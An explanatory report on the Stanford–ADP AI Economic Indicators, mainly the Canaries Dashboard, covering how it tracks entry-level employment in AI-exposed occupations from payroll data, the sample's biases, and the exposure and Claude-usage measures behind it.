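# The Stanford–ADP AI Economic Indicators: How They Track AI Adoption and Entry-Level Employment

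## The June 2026 launch and the ideas behind the indicators

The AI Economic Indicators are a free public website with regularly updated data on how artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting jobs, economic growth and the use of technology. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, launched the site on 10 June 2026. The lab belongs to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) co-sponsors it. At launch, the lab said it hoped to serve policymakers, researchers, employers and workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

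The site opened with three dashboards. The lab produces the Transformation Tracker and the Adoption Monitor on its own, and works on the Canaries Dashboard with ADP Research, the economics arm of the payroll company ADP. The Canaries Dashboard draws on records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, which serves the employers of about one in six American workers. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, heads ADP Research. The lab's recommended citations list ADP Research as a co-author of only the Canaries Dashboard.

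Connacher Murphy, a research manager at the lab, turns its studies into measures that the team can update often. Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen wrote the study behind the Canaries Dashboard with Brynjolfsson and are on the dashboard's research team. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom co-authored an international survey of firms that supplies part of the Adoption Monitor.

### The three dashboards

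The Canaries Dashboard shows employment by workers' age and by their occupation's AI exposure, meaning the extent to which AI could do or speed up its tasks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the dashboard monthly from payroll records. It is meant to give early warning, so it singles out the groups of workers where an effect of AI might appear first.

The Transformation Tracker covers the whole US economy with 12 statistics, including productivity growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. For each one, the lab grades how strongly recent figures point towards explosive, AI-driven growth. On the dashboard's page, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab promises monthly updates and credits the idea to the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus. In 2021, Nordhaus asked whether advances in computing were about to push growth across a threshold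 and concluded that they were not.

The Adoption Monitor collects surveys in which individuals and company executives report their own use of AI. It has no monthly schedule because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds results as survey teams publish them. The lab warns on the monitor's page, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), that people may overlook AI built into other software, and that wide adoption is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large economic effect.

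The Transformation Tracker was called the Takeoff Tracker at launch, and early coverage uses that name. The first edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research note, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), also uses "takeoff" throughout. The lab had switched to "transformation" by 10 August 2026, when it revised the note. The revision did not change the 12 indicators or their May 2026 grades.

### What official statistics miss

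Government agencies designed their employment statistics long before generative AI, and for other purposes. A researcher studying whether AI affects young software developers needs recent data that record both age and occupation and cover enough young developers to give a stable estimate. Each of the main US sources fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, records age and occupation and comes out quickly, but its sample is small. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, put the number of employed people in it at 44,000 to 51,000 a month since 2021, across all ages. If about 7.4 percent of them were aged 22 to 25, the share in the Canaries Dashboard's sample, the survey would reach some 3,300 to 3,800 such workers. That would average around five people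 for each of the more than 730 occupations on the dashboard, so a few different answers could turn a rise into a fall. The payroll sample in the 2025 paper held between 250,000 and 350,000 workers of that age each month.

The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages draws on tax records and covers almost all US employment, so sampling error is not a concern. But it is published only quarterly, and it counts jobs by industry and place without recording workers' ages or occupations. Researchers who use it to study AI have to estimate an industry's exposure to it from the industry's mix of occupations, and they cannot separate a firm's junior staff from its senior staff.

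Payroll records are both timely and detailed, but ADP's clients are not a random selection of American employers. The lab calls its sample large "but not necessarily representative" and presents the Canaries Dashboard as a complement to nationally representative data. This seems right because the payroll figures can give an early warning, and the slower or smaller official sources can help show whether it holds nationally.

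Age matters here because total employment can rise while employment in a small age group falls. Suppose an economy has 100,000 workers, of whom 7,400 are aged 22 to 25. If employment in that group falls by 10 percent over a year (740 jobs) while employment of everyone else grows by 2 percent (1,852 jobs), total employment still rises by 1,112, or 1.1 percent. It would have risen by 2 percent if the young group had grown at the same rate as everyone else. An economist who saw only the total could easily attribute that difference of less than one percentage point to an ordinary slowdown.

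The lab also argues that official statistics can miss some of AI's benefits to consumers, a problem that better employment data would not fix. When a free tool replaces something people used to pay for, for example, conventional price measures do not capture the benefit, and output figures may understate the gain. None of the dashboards at launch measured these benefits.

### From a paper to a monthly display

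The platform grew out of the Canaries paper, first released on 26 August 2025. In it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among early-career workers (aged 22 to 25) in the most exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. The title refers to the canaries that miners took underground because bad air would overcome the birds first. The authors suggest that what happens to young workers in exposed occupations may similarly foreshadow wider effects.

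The paper relied on ADP's payroll data, and ADP Research was already working with the lab to produce the National Employment Report, a monthly measure of private-sector employment (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). That report uses payroll data on more than 26 million employees, while the Canaries Dashboard began with a selected sample of 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two. Writing in *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives the 4.6 million figure but also says the dashboard processes data on one in six American workers, which is the reach of ADP's whole business.

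The paper drew objections at once. Lichtenberg recounts that economists at Google blamed the slump on higher interest rates, while others pointed to over-hiring by technology companies, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. Some of these explanations lead to different predictions. For example, a slump caused by high interest rates should ease once rates fall, whereas an effect of AI might grow as the technology improves. Checking these predictions requires data from after the period the paper covers, which a monthly series can provide.

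Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen give much the same reason for building the platform. They revised the paper in November 2025 and August 2026, and in a summary of the second revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say they wanted to measure the changes continuously instead of relying on occasional snapshots. The paper contains the statistical tests of rival explanations, while the dashboard now repeats the main employment comparisons each month, mostly without those tests.

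### The basic concepts

Payroll records contain job titles, which employers word as they please. ADP has more than 7,000 standardized titles, and its researchers match each one to a code from the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's system for classifying jobs. The lab uses the code to link each worker's record to outside information about the occupation, including its AI exposure.

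The exposure scores on the dashboard come mainly from a 2024 *Science* paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Software developers and customer service representatives score high, and home health aides score low. A score describes the tasks of an occupation, so a customer service agent whose employer forbids AI has the same score as one who uses it all day.

The lab ranks the occupations by exposure score and divides them into five quintiles. Each quintile holds a fifth of the occupations but not a fifth of the workers, because occupations differ greatly in size. In November 2022, the most exposed quintile contained 38.3 percent of the workers in the dashboard's sample, and the least exposed contained 6.4 percent.

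To compare groups of such different sizes, the lab uses an employment index. It divides a group's headcount in a given month by the same group's headcount in November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and scales the result so that November 2022 equals 100:

employment index = 100 × (headcount in the month ÷ headcount in November 2022)

The index measures the proportional change in a group's employment since the starting month, not the number of jobs involved. A group that shrinks from 2,000 workers to 1,800 has an index of 90, and so does one that shrinks from 200,000 to 180,000. The choice of starting month also matters, since a group that was unusually large in November 2022 would show a decline just by returning to its normal size.

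When a company with 5,000 employees moves its payroll to ADP, 5,000 people are added to the payroll data even though nobody has found a job. To avoid counting such changes as hiring, the lab uses a balanced sample, a fixed set of firms with records for the whole five-year period. This method leaves out jobs created at new firms and jobs lost at firms that close.

All of these tools describe how employment changed in one group compared with another. A causal estimate of how much of that change was due to AI would require knowing what employment would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually use a comparison group instead, here young workers in less exposed occupations. This works only if employment in both groups would have changed in the same way without AI. That is a strong assumption for software developers and home health aides, whose employers respond to different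 markets and funding sources.

The lab accepts this limit. It says the Canaries Dashboard measures correlation between exposure and employment, and it thinks causes other than AI probably drove the earlier part of the declines. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, was less cautious. In *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, an ADP newsletter column from the week after the launch, Richardson wrote that the dashboard had already shown AI's effects on software development and customer service. The data support the claim that employment of young workers in those occupations fell, but they do not by themselves establish that AI caused the fall.

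### Plans, funding and ties to ADP

The lab plans to expand the site. The home page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, lists five questions about employment and wages, economy-wide output, benefits to consumers, hiring and skills, and how people use AI. The launch dashboards barely covered consumer benefits and changing skill requirements. To measure consumer benefits, the lab plans to use GDP-B, its own project on benefits that standard economic accounts leave out, and add the result to the Transformation Tracker. It also plans a larger, reweighted payroll sample and more measures of AI exposure. Christie Ko, the lab's executive director, called the launch version "the tip of the iceberg". The work is to become part of a larger Stanford AI Economics Observatory, which the lab described as forthcoming in the notice for its July 2026 webinar, Stanford Digital Economy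 Lab's *Tracking AI’s Impact* (2026).

Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Siegel Family Endowment and individual donors fund the platform. The lab paid for the research behind the 2025 paper, and ADP provided access to the data. Brynjolfsson has a commercial interest in the wider field because he co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures the use of AI in businesses. The lab lists this role in his biography.

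Besides supplying the payroll data, ADP belongs to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Corporate Affiliate Program*, through which companies support research, and funds a project unrelated to the Canaries work. Under the program's rules, a member that gives additional money may ask for it to go to a particular research area or faculty member, but the program's director decides how to use it, and the lab must share the results with all members and the public. ADP may review the Canaries paper only to protect confidential information, so it has no right to change or block the paper's conclusions. It does have influence through its control of the records, because the monthly series can continue only as long as ADP keeps providing them.

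## The ADP payroll records and the firms they cover

Each time ADP runs a client's payroll, it records the date and amount of every worker's pay, along with details about the worker and the employer. For research on AI and young workers, the useful details are year of birth, job title, full-time status, and the firm, which researchers see only as an anonymous identifier. The data do not depend on survey responses, which is a growing advantage because the response rate of the official monthly survey of employers fell from 61 percent in April 2015 to 42.6 percent in March 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*. But the records cover only employers that buy ADP's services.

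For privacy reasons, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see only a worker's year of birth, so they estimate age by assigning a birth month based on the national distribution of birth months. This affects only workers at the edges of an age group. For example, someone born in 2000 turns 26 in 2026, and the assigned month determines when that person leaves the early-career group.

*How representative is ADP employment data?*, an October 2025 note by Brynjolfsson and Richardson, distinguishes active employment (everyone on a company's payroll) from paid employment (everyone who received pay in the period). The distinction mattered during the pandemic, when many workers stayed on the payroll without pay. The Canaries paper counts only workers with positive earnings.

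### From 26 million workers to 4.6 million

ADP runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at over 500,000 employers, including about one in five private-sector workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* uses far fewer of these records. According to its method notes, a firm must have five years of employment history with ADP, and a worker must have an occupation code. The first condition keeps the set of firms fixed, but workers still join, leave and grow older, and the dashboard measures the net result.

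At launch, the window covered the five years ending in April 2026. The 25,000 firms in what Richardson calls a "curated sample" make up about 5 percent of ADP's employers. In November 2022 they employed 4.6 million workers with an occupation code, equal to nearly 18 percent of the 26 million workers across all ADP employers. The sampled firms averaged 184 of these workers each, compared with about 52 workers per employer across ADP. The comparison is rough because the headcounts come from different dates, but it suggests that the sampling rules strongly favour larger employers.

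Each month, the lab moves the window forward. It then removes clients that have left ADP from the entire series, including the November 2022 starting point, and adds clients that have just completed five years. Past values of the employment index can therefore change between releases even when there were no errors to correct. By the end of 2027, a five-year window will no longer reach back to November 2022, so the lab will have to lengthen the window or choose another starting month.

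For the August 2026 revision of the Canaries paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a related but separate sample. They kept firms with earnings records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and counted their full-time workers under the age of 70, which gave between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. To study the years before ChatGPT, they also built a sample of firms present since January 2018, which is smaller because fewer firms have records going back that far. The results were similar when they added part-time and temporary workers.

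The lab says the dashboard largely follows the paper's method, but mentions no limit on age or working hours in its notes. A gap of a point or two between a dashboard figure and the paper's may therefore come from differences in the samples rather than a change in the labour market.

### From job titles to occupations

Employers' job titles can be very specific, and even ADP's standardized list includes "search engine optimization specialist" and "plant documentation control specialist". ADP's researchers match each title to an occupation, also using the job description, industry and location. More than 7,000 titles map to some 730 occupations, an average of about ten titles per occupation. These matches are estimates, and a mistake with a common title would put everyone who holds it in the wrong occupation and perhaps the wrong exposure quintile.

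Brynjolfsson and colleagues also have to convert occupation codes, because ADP uses the 2010 edition of the government's occupational classification, while the main AI exposure scores use the more detailed codes of the 2018 edition. They shorten the detailed codes to six digits and translate them with a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). On the dashboard, the lab also merges some occupations so that they match across the exposure datasets. The researchers improved the translation for the August 2026 revision, which changed some regression estimates but not the main patterns.

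Missing job titles are a bigger problem. About 30 percent of the workers in ADP's system have no title, and without one a worker has no occupation code or exposure score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill each gap with the worker's most recent earlier code or, if there is none, the worker's next recorded code. They exclude records that still have no code.

This approach assumes that people stay in the same occupation while their title is missing, which will sometimes be wrong, especially for young workers who are promoted early. It did reduce a spike in missing codes in September and October 2025 that could have looked like a sudden loss of jobs. The researchers could not prove that titles go missing at random. They found that trends in missing codes differed little by age but more by sector.

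They repeated the main comparison without the filling to see whether it affected the results. The table shows the June 2026 employment index for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile.

| Treatment of missing codes | Employment index (November 2022 = 100) |
|---|---|
| No filling | 92 |
| Earlier codes carried forward | 93 |
| Earlier codes carried forward and later codes carried back (main method) | 88 |

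Employment falls in the most exposed quintile and grows in the least exposed quintiles under all three methods, which supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of method does not drive their findings. The size of the decline does depend on the method, however. It is 12 percent with the main method and 8 percent with no filling.

Carrying codes back probably lowers the index because it enlarges the starting headcount more than the final one. For example, it adds a worker who has no title in November 2022 but gains one in 2024 to the November 2022 headcount. It can't add anyone to the June 2026 headcount because there are no later records. If titles go missing at similar rates in every exposure quintile, the effect should largely cancel out when the researchers compare quintiles, but not when they measure the fall within a single quintile.

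The lab's notes on the dashboard require an occupation code but give no rule for filling in missing codes, so it is unclear whether the monthly figures have the same sensitivity.

### Who is over-represented

ADP's full client base differs from the national mix of employers. In their October 2025 note, Brynjolfsson and Richardson compared it with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. Manufacturers held 9 percent of ADP's payroll accounts but made up 3.5 percent of workplaces in the census. Construction accounted for 4.6 percent of ADP's active employees but 6.1 percent of private-sector employment nationally. ADP's clients are also larger than average and concentrated in the Northeast.

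Small employers are also under-represented in ADP's data, though less than in the sample for the monthly BLS survey. Employers with fewer than 50 people accounted for 43.9 percent of employment in the census, 32.4 percent of ADP's active employees, and less than 3 percent of the BLS sample. However, BLS designs its survey to be statistically representative and can correct for the imbalance through weighting.

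The balanced sample loses much of this coverage of small employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, an annual record of American firms and their employees, and found that it included very few firms with fewer than ten workers. It also over-represented manufacturing and wholesale trade, and under-represented retail, accommodation and food services. The under-represented industries employ many young people, so the sample misses many ordinary first jobs.

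The researchers also compared young workers in the payroll sample with those in the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. The table gives each sector's share of employment.

| Sector | ADP sample | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34.0% | 21.5% |
| Goods-producing industries | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 18.1% | 20.8% |
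| Education, health and public administration | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Leisure and other services | 9.6% | 13.7% |

Office-based services are heavily overrepresented in the payroll sample, and schools, hospitals and government are heavily underrepresented. This fits the paper's finding that the sample also has a larger share of workers in highly exposed occupations than national surveys do, among both men and women.

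The mix of sectors within an exposure quintile can affect its employment index. Exposed workers in the payroll sample are more likely to work at a bank or consulting firm, and less likely to work in a hospital's back office, than exposed workers nationally. If banks cut junior hiring while hospitals expand it, the sample will exaggerate the national decline. The sector mix may help explain why the divergence is weaker in national surveys. Having too many exposed workers in the sample does not by itself create a decline among them, because a quintile's index does not depend on its size.

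### What a fixed set of firms leaves out

Employment in the paper's balanced sample grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. This was about twice the growth in official BLS figures, which show increases of 2.8 percent in private employment and 3.1 percent in all nonfarm employment.

Part of the reason is that a balanced sample contains only surviving firms. Suppose ten firms have 100 workers each. Over five years, nine of them grow to 105 workers, the tenth closes, and a new firm opens with 80. Total employment rises from 1,000 to 1,025, or 2.5 percent. Employment at the nine surviving firms rises from 900 to 945, or 5 percent.

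ADP's clients also tend to grow faster than other employers. In *Bias in data*, Tim Decker, the lead architect of ADP's National Employment Report, shows this for manufacturing from 2010 to 2023. He included only hiring and departures at firms while they were clients, so a manufacturer joining ADP did not count as growth. Even so, employment at ADP's manufacturers grew far more than in the official census. Brynjolfsson and Richardson suggest that employers able to pay an outside company to run their payroll are probably more profitable than those that do it themselves.

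If these biases raise employment in every group by the same proportion, they cancel out when the lab compares young workers in more and less exposed occupations. The comparison is still skewed if ADP's long-standing clients treat exposed junior jobs differently than other employers do. For example, large, established companies might be quicker to adopt AI or more willing to leave junior posts unfilled.

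The biases matter more for the paper's finding of no widespread job losses. The sample's 6 percent growth is weak evidence for that finding because the sample leaves out every firm that closed. The official figures, which include closures, are better evidence, and they still show growth, though it is slower.

In the paper's unbalanced sample, where firms can enter and leave, total employment fell by 3.7 percent while national employment rose. This fall does not reliably measure job losses, because a company that moves its payroll to a competitor of ADP disappears from the records just as a bankrupt one does. Still, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their main comparison with the unbalanced sample, they found a similar pattern by age and exposure. Restricting the main sample to a fixed set of firms therefore does not appear to have produced the divergence among young workers.

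This check cannot show what happened at firms that never used ADP. If established companies stopped hiring junior programmers and start-ups hired them instead, the payroll data would show the lost jobs but miss most of the new ones. The authors call this shift to firms outside the sample a particular concern, and applications to start new businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level. But they also cite research suggesting that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs, so they would be unlikely to hire many junior workers. The question remains open because such start-ups are a tiny share of new businesses.

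The monthly BLS survey has a similar problem because it also measures job growth at establishments that continue from one month to the next. Ryan Decker (2025), who is not the Decker at ADP, explains in a presentation that BLS adds a forecast of the net effect of openings and closures, which supplies a large share of published job growth. BLS also corrects its totals each year against the census. The Canaries Dashboard has neither adjustment.

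### How the National Employment Report differs

ADP does make such corrections in its National Employment Report. The company launched the report in 2006 as a forecast of the official BLS figure and rebuilt it with the Stanford lab in 2022 as an independent measure of private employment. The report uses data from all of ADP's clients, counts active employees, and measures employment each month for the week containing the 12th, as BLS does.

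ADP starts by weighting its data to match the official census by industry, state and employer size. If small restaurants in Ohio have too few workers in ADP's data, each one counts for more. ADP then corrects for its clients' faster growth. Decker describes the correction as a straight-line formula:

adjusted employment = m × ADP employment + b

Here, m stretches or shrinks the ADP series and b moves it up or down. ADP chooses the two numbers that bring its past figures closest to the census. It estimates a separate pair for each year because a single pair for the whole series would depend on where the series starts and ends, and so would keep changing as new data arrived. The census does not yet cover the latest months, so ADP has to assume that the recent bias continues. Richardson and Decker (2026) say in *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report* that ADP now updates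 this correction with each quarterly census release instead of once a year.

The result is an estimate of jobs in the whole private sector. On 2 December 2026, ADP reported that private employers had added 76,000 jobs in November, and it lowered its October figure to 67,000 (Kazin, 2026, *Private sector added 76,000 jobs in November, below expectations, ADP says*). The Canaries Dashboard cannot support such a national estimate. A 5 percent fall in one of its indices applies to the workers in its sample, so multiplying that percentage by the number of such workers in the country would not give a reliable count of lost jobs.

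In an October 2025 note, Brynjolfsson and Richardson say that ADP data are representative of the American workforce. They support this partly by comparing ADP's unweighted client base with the census, but that comparison also shows the gaps in manufacturing and among small employers. Their conclusion refers to the National Employment Report after weighting. For the first half of 2025, the revised BLS estimate ended only 14,000 jobs above the report's. Brynjolfsson and Richardson both help to produce that report. Their conclusion does not apply to the unweighted sample of 25,000 firms, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says represents neither the whole labour market nor all of ADP's clients.

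The lab plans to reweight the sample, which could bring its mix of industries and firm sizes closer to the national mix. Reweighting could not fully correct the figures for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, because ADP's benchmark census does not record age or occupation. The lab would have to assume that, within each industry, state and size class, ADP's clients treat these workers as other employers do.

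### What outsiders can check

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP's proprietary payroll records under an agreement that prevents them from publishing the individual data. Anyone can download the occupation-level results behind the paper's figures from the Canaries Dashboard, where the lab updates them monthly, and the authors will provide their code on request. Outside researchers can therefore examine the method and the published series, but they would need the underlying records to change the sampling rules, the treatment of missing titles or the assignment of titles to occupations.

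ADP hides each firm's identity, so the Stanford researchers cannot link a company's payroll to outside evidence of whether it uses AI, such as its job advertisements or earnings calls.

The National Employment Report is more open to scrutiny than the Canaries data. ADP (2025) publishes the report's historical files, pay data and method. Since October 2025 it has also released a more frequent estimate, the NER Pulse, which averages weekly changes in employment over four weeks. In June 2026, some readers noticed that the report's history file did not match the Pulse figures. Richardson acknowledged that ADP had used an outdated reference file and replaced it. Readers could find the mistake because ADP had published two versions of the same series. In the Canaries data, probably only ADP or the Stanford team could find an error in the individual records.

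Access to ADP's data can also end. Pew Research Center reported during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 that ADP had until recently supplied some of its data to the Federal Reserve, which used them to get a more up-to-date view of the economy.

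## Task ratings and chatbot logs as measures of AI exposure

Payroll records give a worker's occupation but don't show what AI can do in it, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues use two outside measures. The dashboard's exposure quintiles are based on ratings of how far a language model could speed up each occupation's tasks. Its split between automation and complementary use comes from logs of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. These logs show which tasks people bring to Claude and how they use it.

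### From task ratings to the β score

The ratings start with O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the working-paper version of the *Science* article, used an edition with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. The researchers gave each task one of three labels, based on whether a large language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs for it without lowering the quality.

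| Label | Meaning | Example from the rating instructions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality | Repairing products that failed an inspection | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone, used through a chat window, halves the time | Applying computing theory to new uses | 1 |
| E2 | The model alone is not enough, but software built on it could halve the time | Negotiating purchases or contracts | 0.5 |

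Human raters applied these labels, and so did an early version of GPT-4, working from slightly different instructions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use GPT-4's labels, from which they take a score called β for each occupation:

β = share of tasks labeled E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks labeled E2

Tasks that O\*NET classes as core count twice as much in the shares as supplemental ones. E2 tasks count for only half a point because someone must first invest in building the software.

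GPT-4 labeled every task of accountants and auditors either E1 or E2, so their β must lie between 0.5 and 1. To use invented counts, suppose they had ten core tasks, four of them E1, and five supplemental tasks, one of them E1. The core tasks would score 14 points out of 20 and the supplemental tasks 3 out of 5, for a β of 17 ÷ 25, or 0.68. Accountants' real score is high enough to put them in the top quintile. Dishwashers have no exposed tasks, so they score zero and fall in the bottom quintile.

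The labels involve a good deal of judgment. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a task had any exposure, but only 66 percent of the time when they also had to distinguish E1 from E2. When Eloundou and colleagues reworded GPT-4's instructions, the median occupation's score fell from 0.34 to 0.24. Quintiles depend only on the order of the occupations, so a general fall in scores would not affect them. But the two sets of instructions produced the same label only 76 percent of the time, so some occupations near a quintile boundary could easily have landed on the other side.

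The score also leaves out how long each task takes. A core task that fills most of an accountant's week counts the same as one that comes up occasionally. Eloundou and colleagues also used O\*NET's ratings of task importance and found no significant change in their results. They acknowledge a more basic problem, that a list of tasks may miss skills that a job requires but nobody writes down.

The main limitation of β for studying entry-level work is that it is assigned to whole occupations. A 23-year-old accountant and a 55-year-old accountant have the same score, even if the younger one does more of the tasks that AI can speed up. The score therefore cannot explain why employment trends differ by age within an occupation. It also doesn't distinguish AI that replaces a worker from AI that makes the worker more productive.

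### Why the quintiles differ in size

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives every occupation equal weight, so each quintile has about 146 occupations but the number of workers can differ. The table shows each quintile's share of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, with examples from the largest occupations in the paper's sample.

| Exposure quintile | Share of workers | Examples of large occupations |
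|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | 6.4% | Freight and stock movers, housekeeping cleaners |
| 2 | 13.7% | Maintenance workers, nursing assistants |
| 3 | 13.9% | Registered nurses, retail salespeople |
| 4 | 27.7% | Sales managers, operations managers |
| 5 (most exposed) | 38.3% | Customer service representatives, accountants |

In the sample of 4.6 million workers, occupations in the top exposure quintile average about 12,000 workers each, compared with 2,000 in the bottom quintile. This is partly because the official classification divides manual work finely. The bottom quintile has separate occupations for people who grind and polish by hand, run grinding machines, or run wood saws, while the top quintile includes broad categories such as "Managers, All Other".

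The mix of employers in the sample seems to matter more. Eloundou and colleagues found little relationship between an occupation's exposure and its size in the national workforce. With no relationship at all, the top two quintiles would hold about 40 percent of workers. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, those quintiles held 34 percent of employed men aged 22 to 25 and 41 percent of employed women that age in the 2022 American Community Survey. In the payroll sample, they held 51 percent of the men and 66 percent of the women. The sample overrepresents office workers, which explains much of the size of its top quintiles.

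The lab could instead have put a fifth of the workers in each group. The bottom group would then have been almost exactly the current first and second quintiles combined, which hold 20.1 percent of workers. The top group would have kept only roughly the highest-scoring half of the current fifth quintile. Weighting occupations equally means the boundaries do not depend on how many people ADP's clients employ in each occupation, which makes it easier to apply the same groups to national surveys.

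The lab weights occupations equally only when it sorts them into quintiles. Each quintile's employment index is based on the number of workers, so customer service representatives affect it far more than travel agents do.

In the payroll sample, the largest occupation in the top quintile is chief executives, ahead of customer service representatives. This is implausible for real companies and suggests that ADP's title matching puts many other senior staff under the chief executive code. The early-career figures should be little affected because few people hold such titles at 25, but the error could affect the older groups used for comparison.

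### How Anthropic classifies Claude conversations

The β score describes what AI could do. To measure what people do with it, the Stanford team uses the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the basis of the first report, Handa, Troy and colleagues (2025) linked more than four million conversations to O\*NET tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the conversations. About 36 percent of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks.

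Claude classifies the conversations. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a complete task, such as formatting a document, or mainly passes results back, for example by pasting in each new error message until a script works. It counts as complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, if the user refines a piece of work together with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check work the user has already done. Claude can also answer "none of the above" and is encouraged to do so liberally. Overall, 57 percent of use was complementary and 43 percent was automation.

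These labels describe how a conversation went, which may differ from its effect on employment. A manager who drafts a marketing plan with Claude over several rounds is using it in a complementary way, but if a junior colleague used to write the first draft, the conversation may also reduce the need for that colleague.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive three measures for each occupation from these data. If 1,000 conversations match an occupation's tasks, and Claude classifies 500 as automation, 300 as complementary and 200 as neither, its automation share is 50 percent and its complementary share is 30 percent. The third measure, overall use, is the occupation's share of all conversations, adjusted for how many people work in it nationally.

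Conversations count toward an occupation based on the task, not the user's job, so a student who asks Claude to fix a programming assignment can add to the figures for programmers. Manual occupations have too few conversations. If none of an occupation's tasks reaches a minimum number of conversations, the researchers assign the occupation to a separate category with a value of zero. More than a fifth of the remaining occupations have an automation share of exactly zero, so the researchers merge the two lowest automation quintiles.

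Even above the minimum, some shares are based on little use. In the lowest fifth of occupations by complementary share, the average occupation accounts for 0.01 percent of conversations. Automation shares also tend to be higher where people use Claude more. The average occupation accounts for 0.73 percent of conversations in the highest automation group, compared with 0.05 percent in the lowest. A difference between these groups could therefore reflect heavy AI use rather than automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns after dropping occupations with little use, but they addressed the problem more directly by putting all three measures into one regression.

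### Automation, complementary use and employment

For each age group, the regression relates the change in an occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026 to its three usage measures:

employment change = a + b₁ × automation share + b₂ × complementary share + b₃ × overall use + error

The regression gives larger occupations more weight. The researchers standardized each usage measure, so its coefficient is the difference in employment growth associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in usage. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. They ran the regression first with the March 2025 release of the Anthropic data and then with the September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 releases combined.

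| Age group | Automation, March 2025 | Automation, later releases | Complementary use, March 2025 | Complementary use, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −0.098\* | −0.084\* | 0.016 | −0.010 |
| 26–30 | −0.036\* | −0.041\* | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| 31–34 | −0.017 | −0.018 | 0.014 | −0.001 |
| 35–40 | −0.014 | −0.018\* | 0.004 | −0.012 |
| 41–49 | −0.008 | −0.008 | 0.024\* | 0.024\* |
| 50 and over | −0.006 | −0.004 | 0.015 | 0.014\* |

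\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Among occupations with the same complementary share and overall use, those with an automation share one standard deviation higher had about 10 percentage points less growth in early-career employment, according to the March 2025 data. The difference was under 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with early-career employment, but it was associated with about 2.4 points more employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

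The later releases give largely similar results, even though the March 2025 data came only from Anthropic's consumer app and the later data also include use through its programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The automation coefficient for the youngest workers is slightly smaller, and the coefficient for complementary use at ages 41 to 49 is unchanged. The complementary coefficient for the youngest workers changes sign, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero in both sets of results.

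Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI may be affecting employment. The complementary result is small and confined to older workers, so the automation result deserves more weight. When the researchers simply group occupations by complementary share, they find no consistent ordering, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard shows the same for early-career workers.

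The regression has no controls beyond the three usage measures, so the automation share may reflect some other feature of the occupations. Anthropic also released its first usage data more than two years after November 2022, when the employment changes begin, and much of the divergence had already happened by then. If companies had moved routine work away from junior staff for other reasons, the remaining staff might then have handed that work to Claude.

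Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use the index to compare states. They divide each state's relative use of Claude by the size of its labor force and sort the states into four tiers. In the tier with the highest use, early-career employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent, the most of any tier. This is consistent with an effect of AI adoption, but states with many Claude users probably also differ in their industries and in how much technology companies expanded during the pandemic.

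### Codified and tacit knowledge

Neither β nor the Claude data explain why AI would affect a junior worker more than a senior one in the same occupation. One theory is that AI substitutes well for codified knowledge, the formal, documented kind learned from courses and manuals. Experienced workers rely more on tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and mentoring and find hard to write down. AI might replace codified knowledge while making tacit knowledge more valuable.

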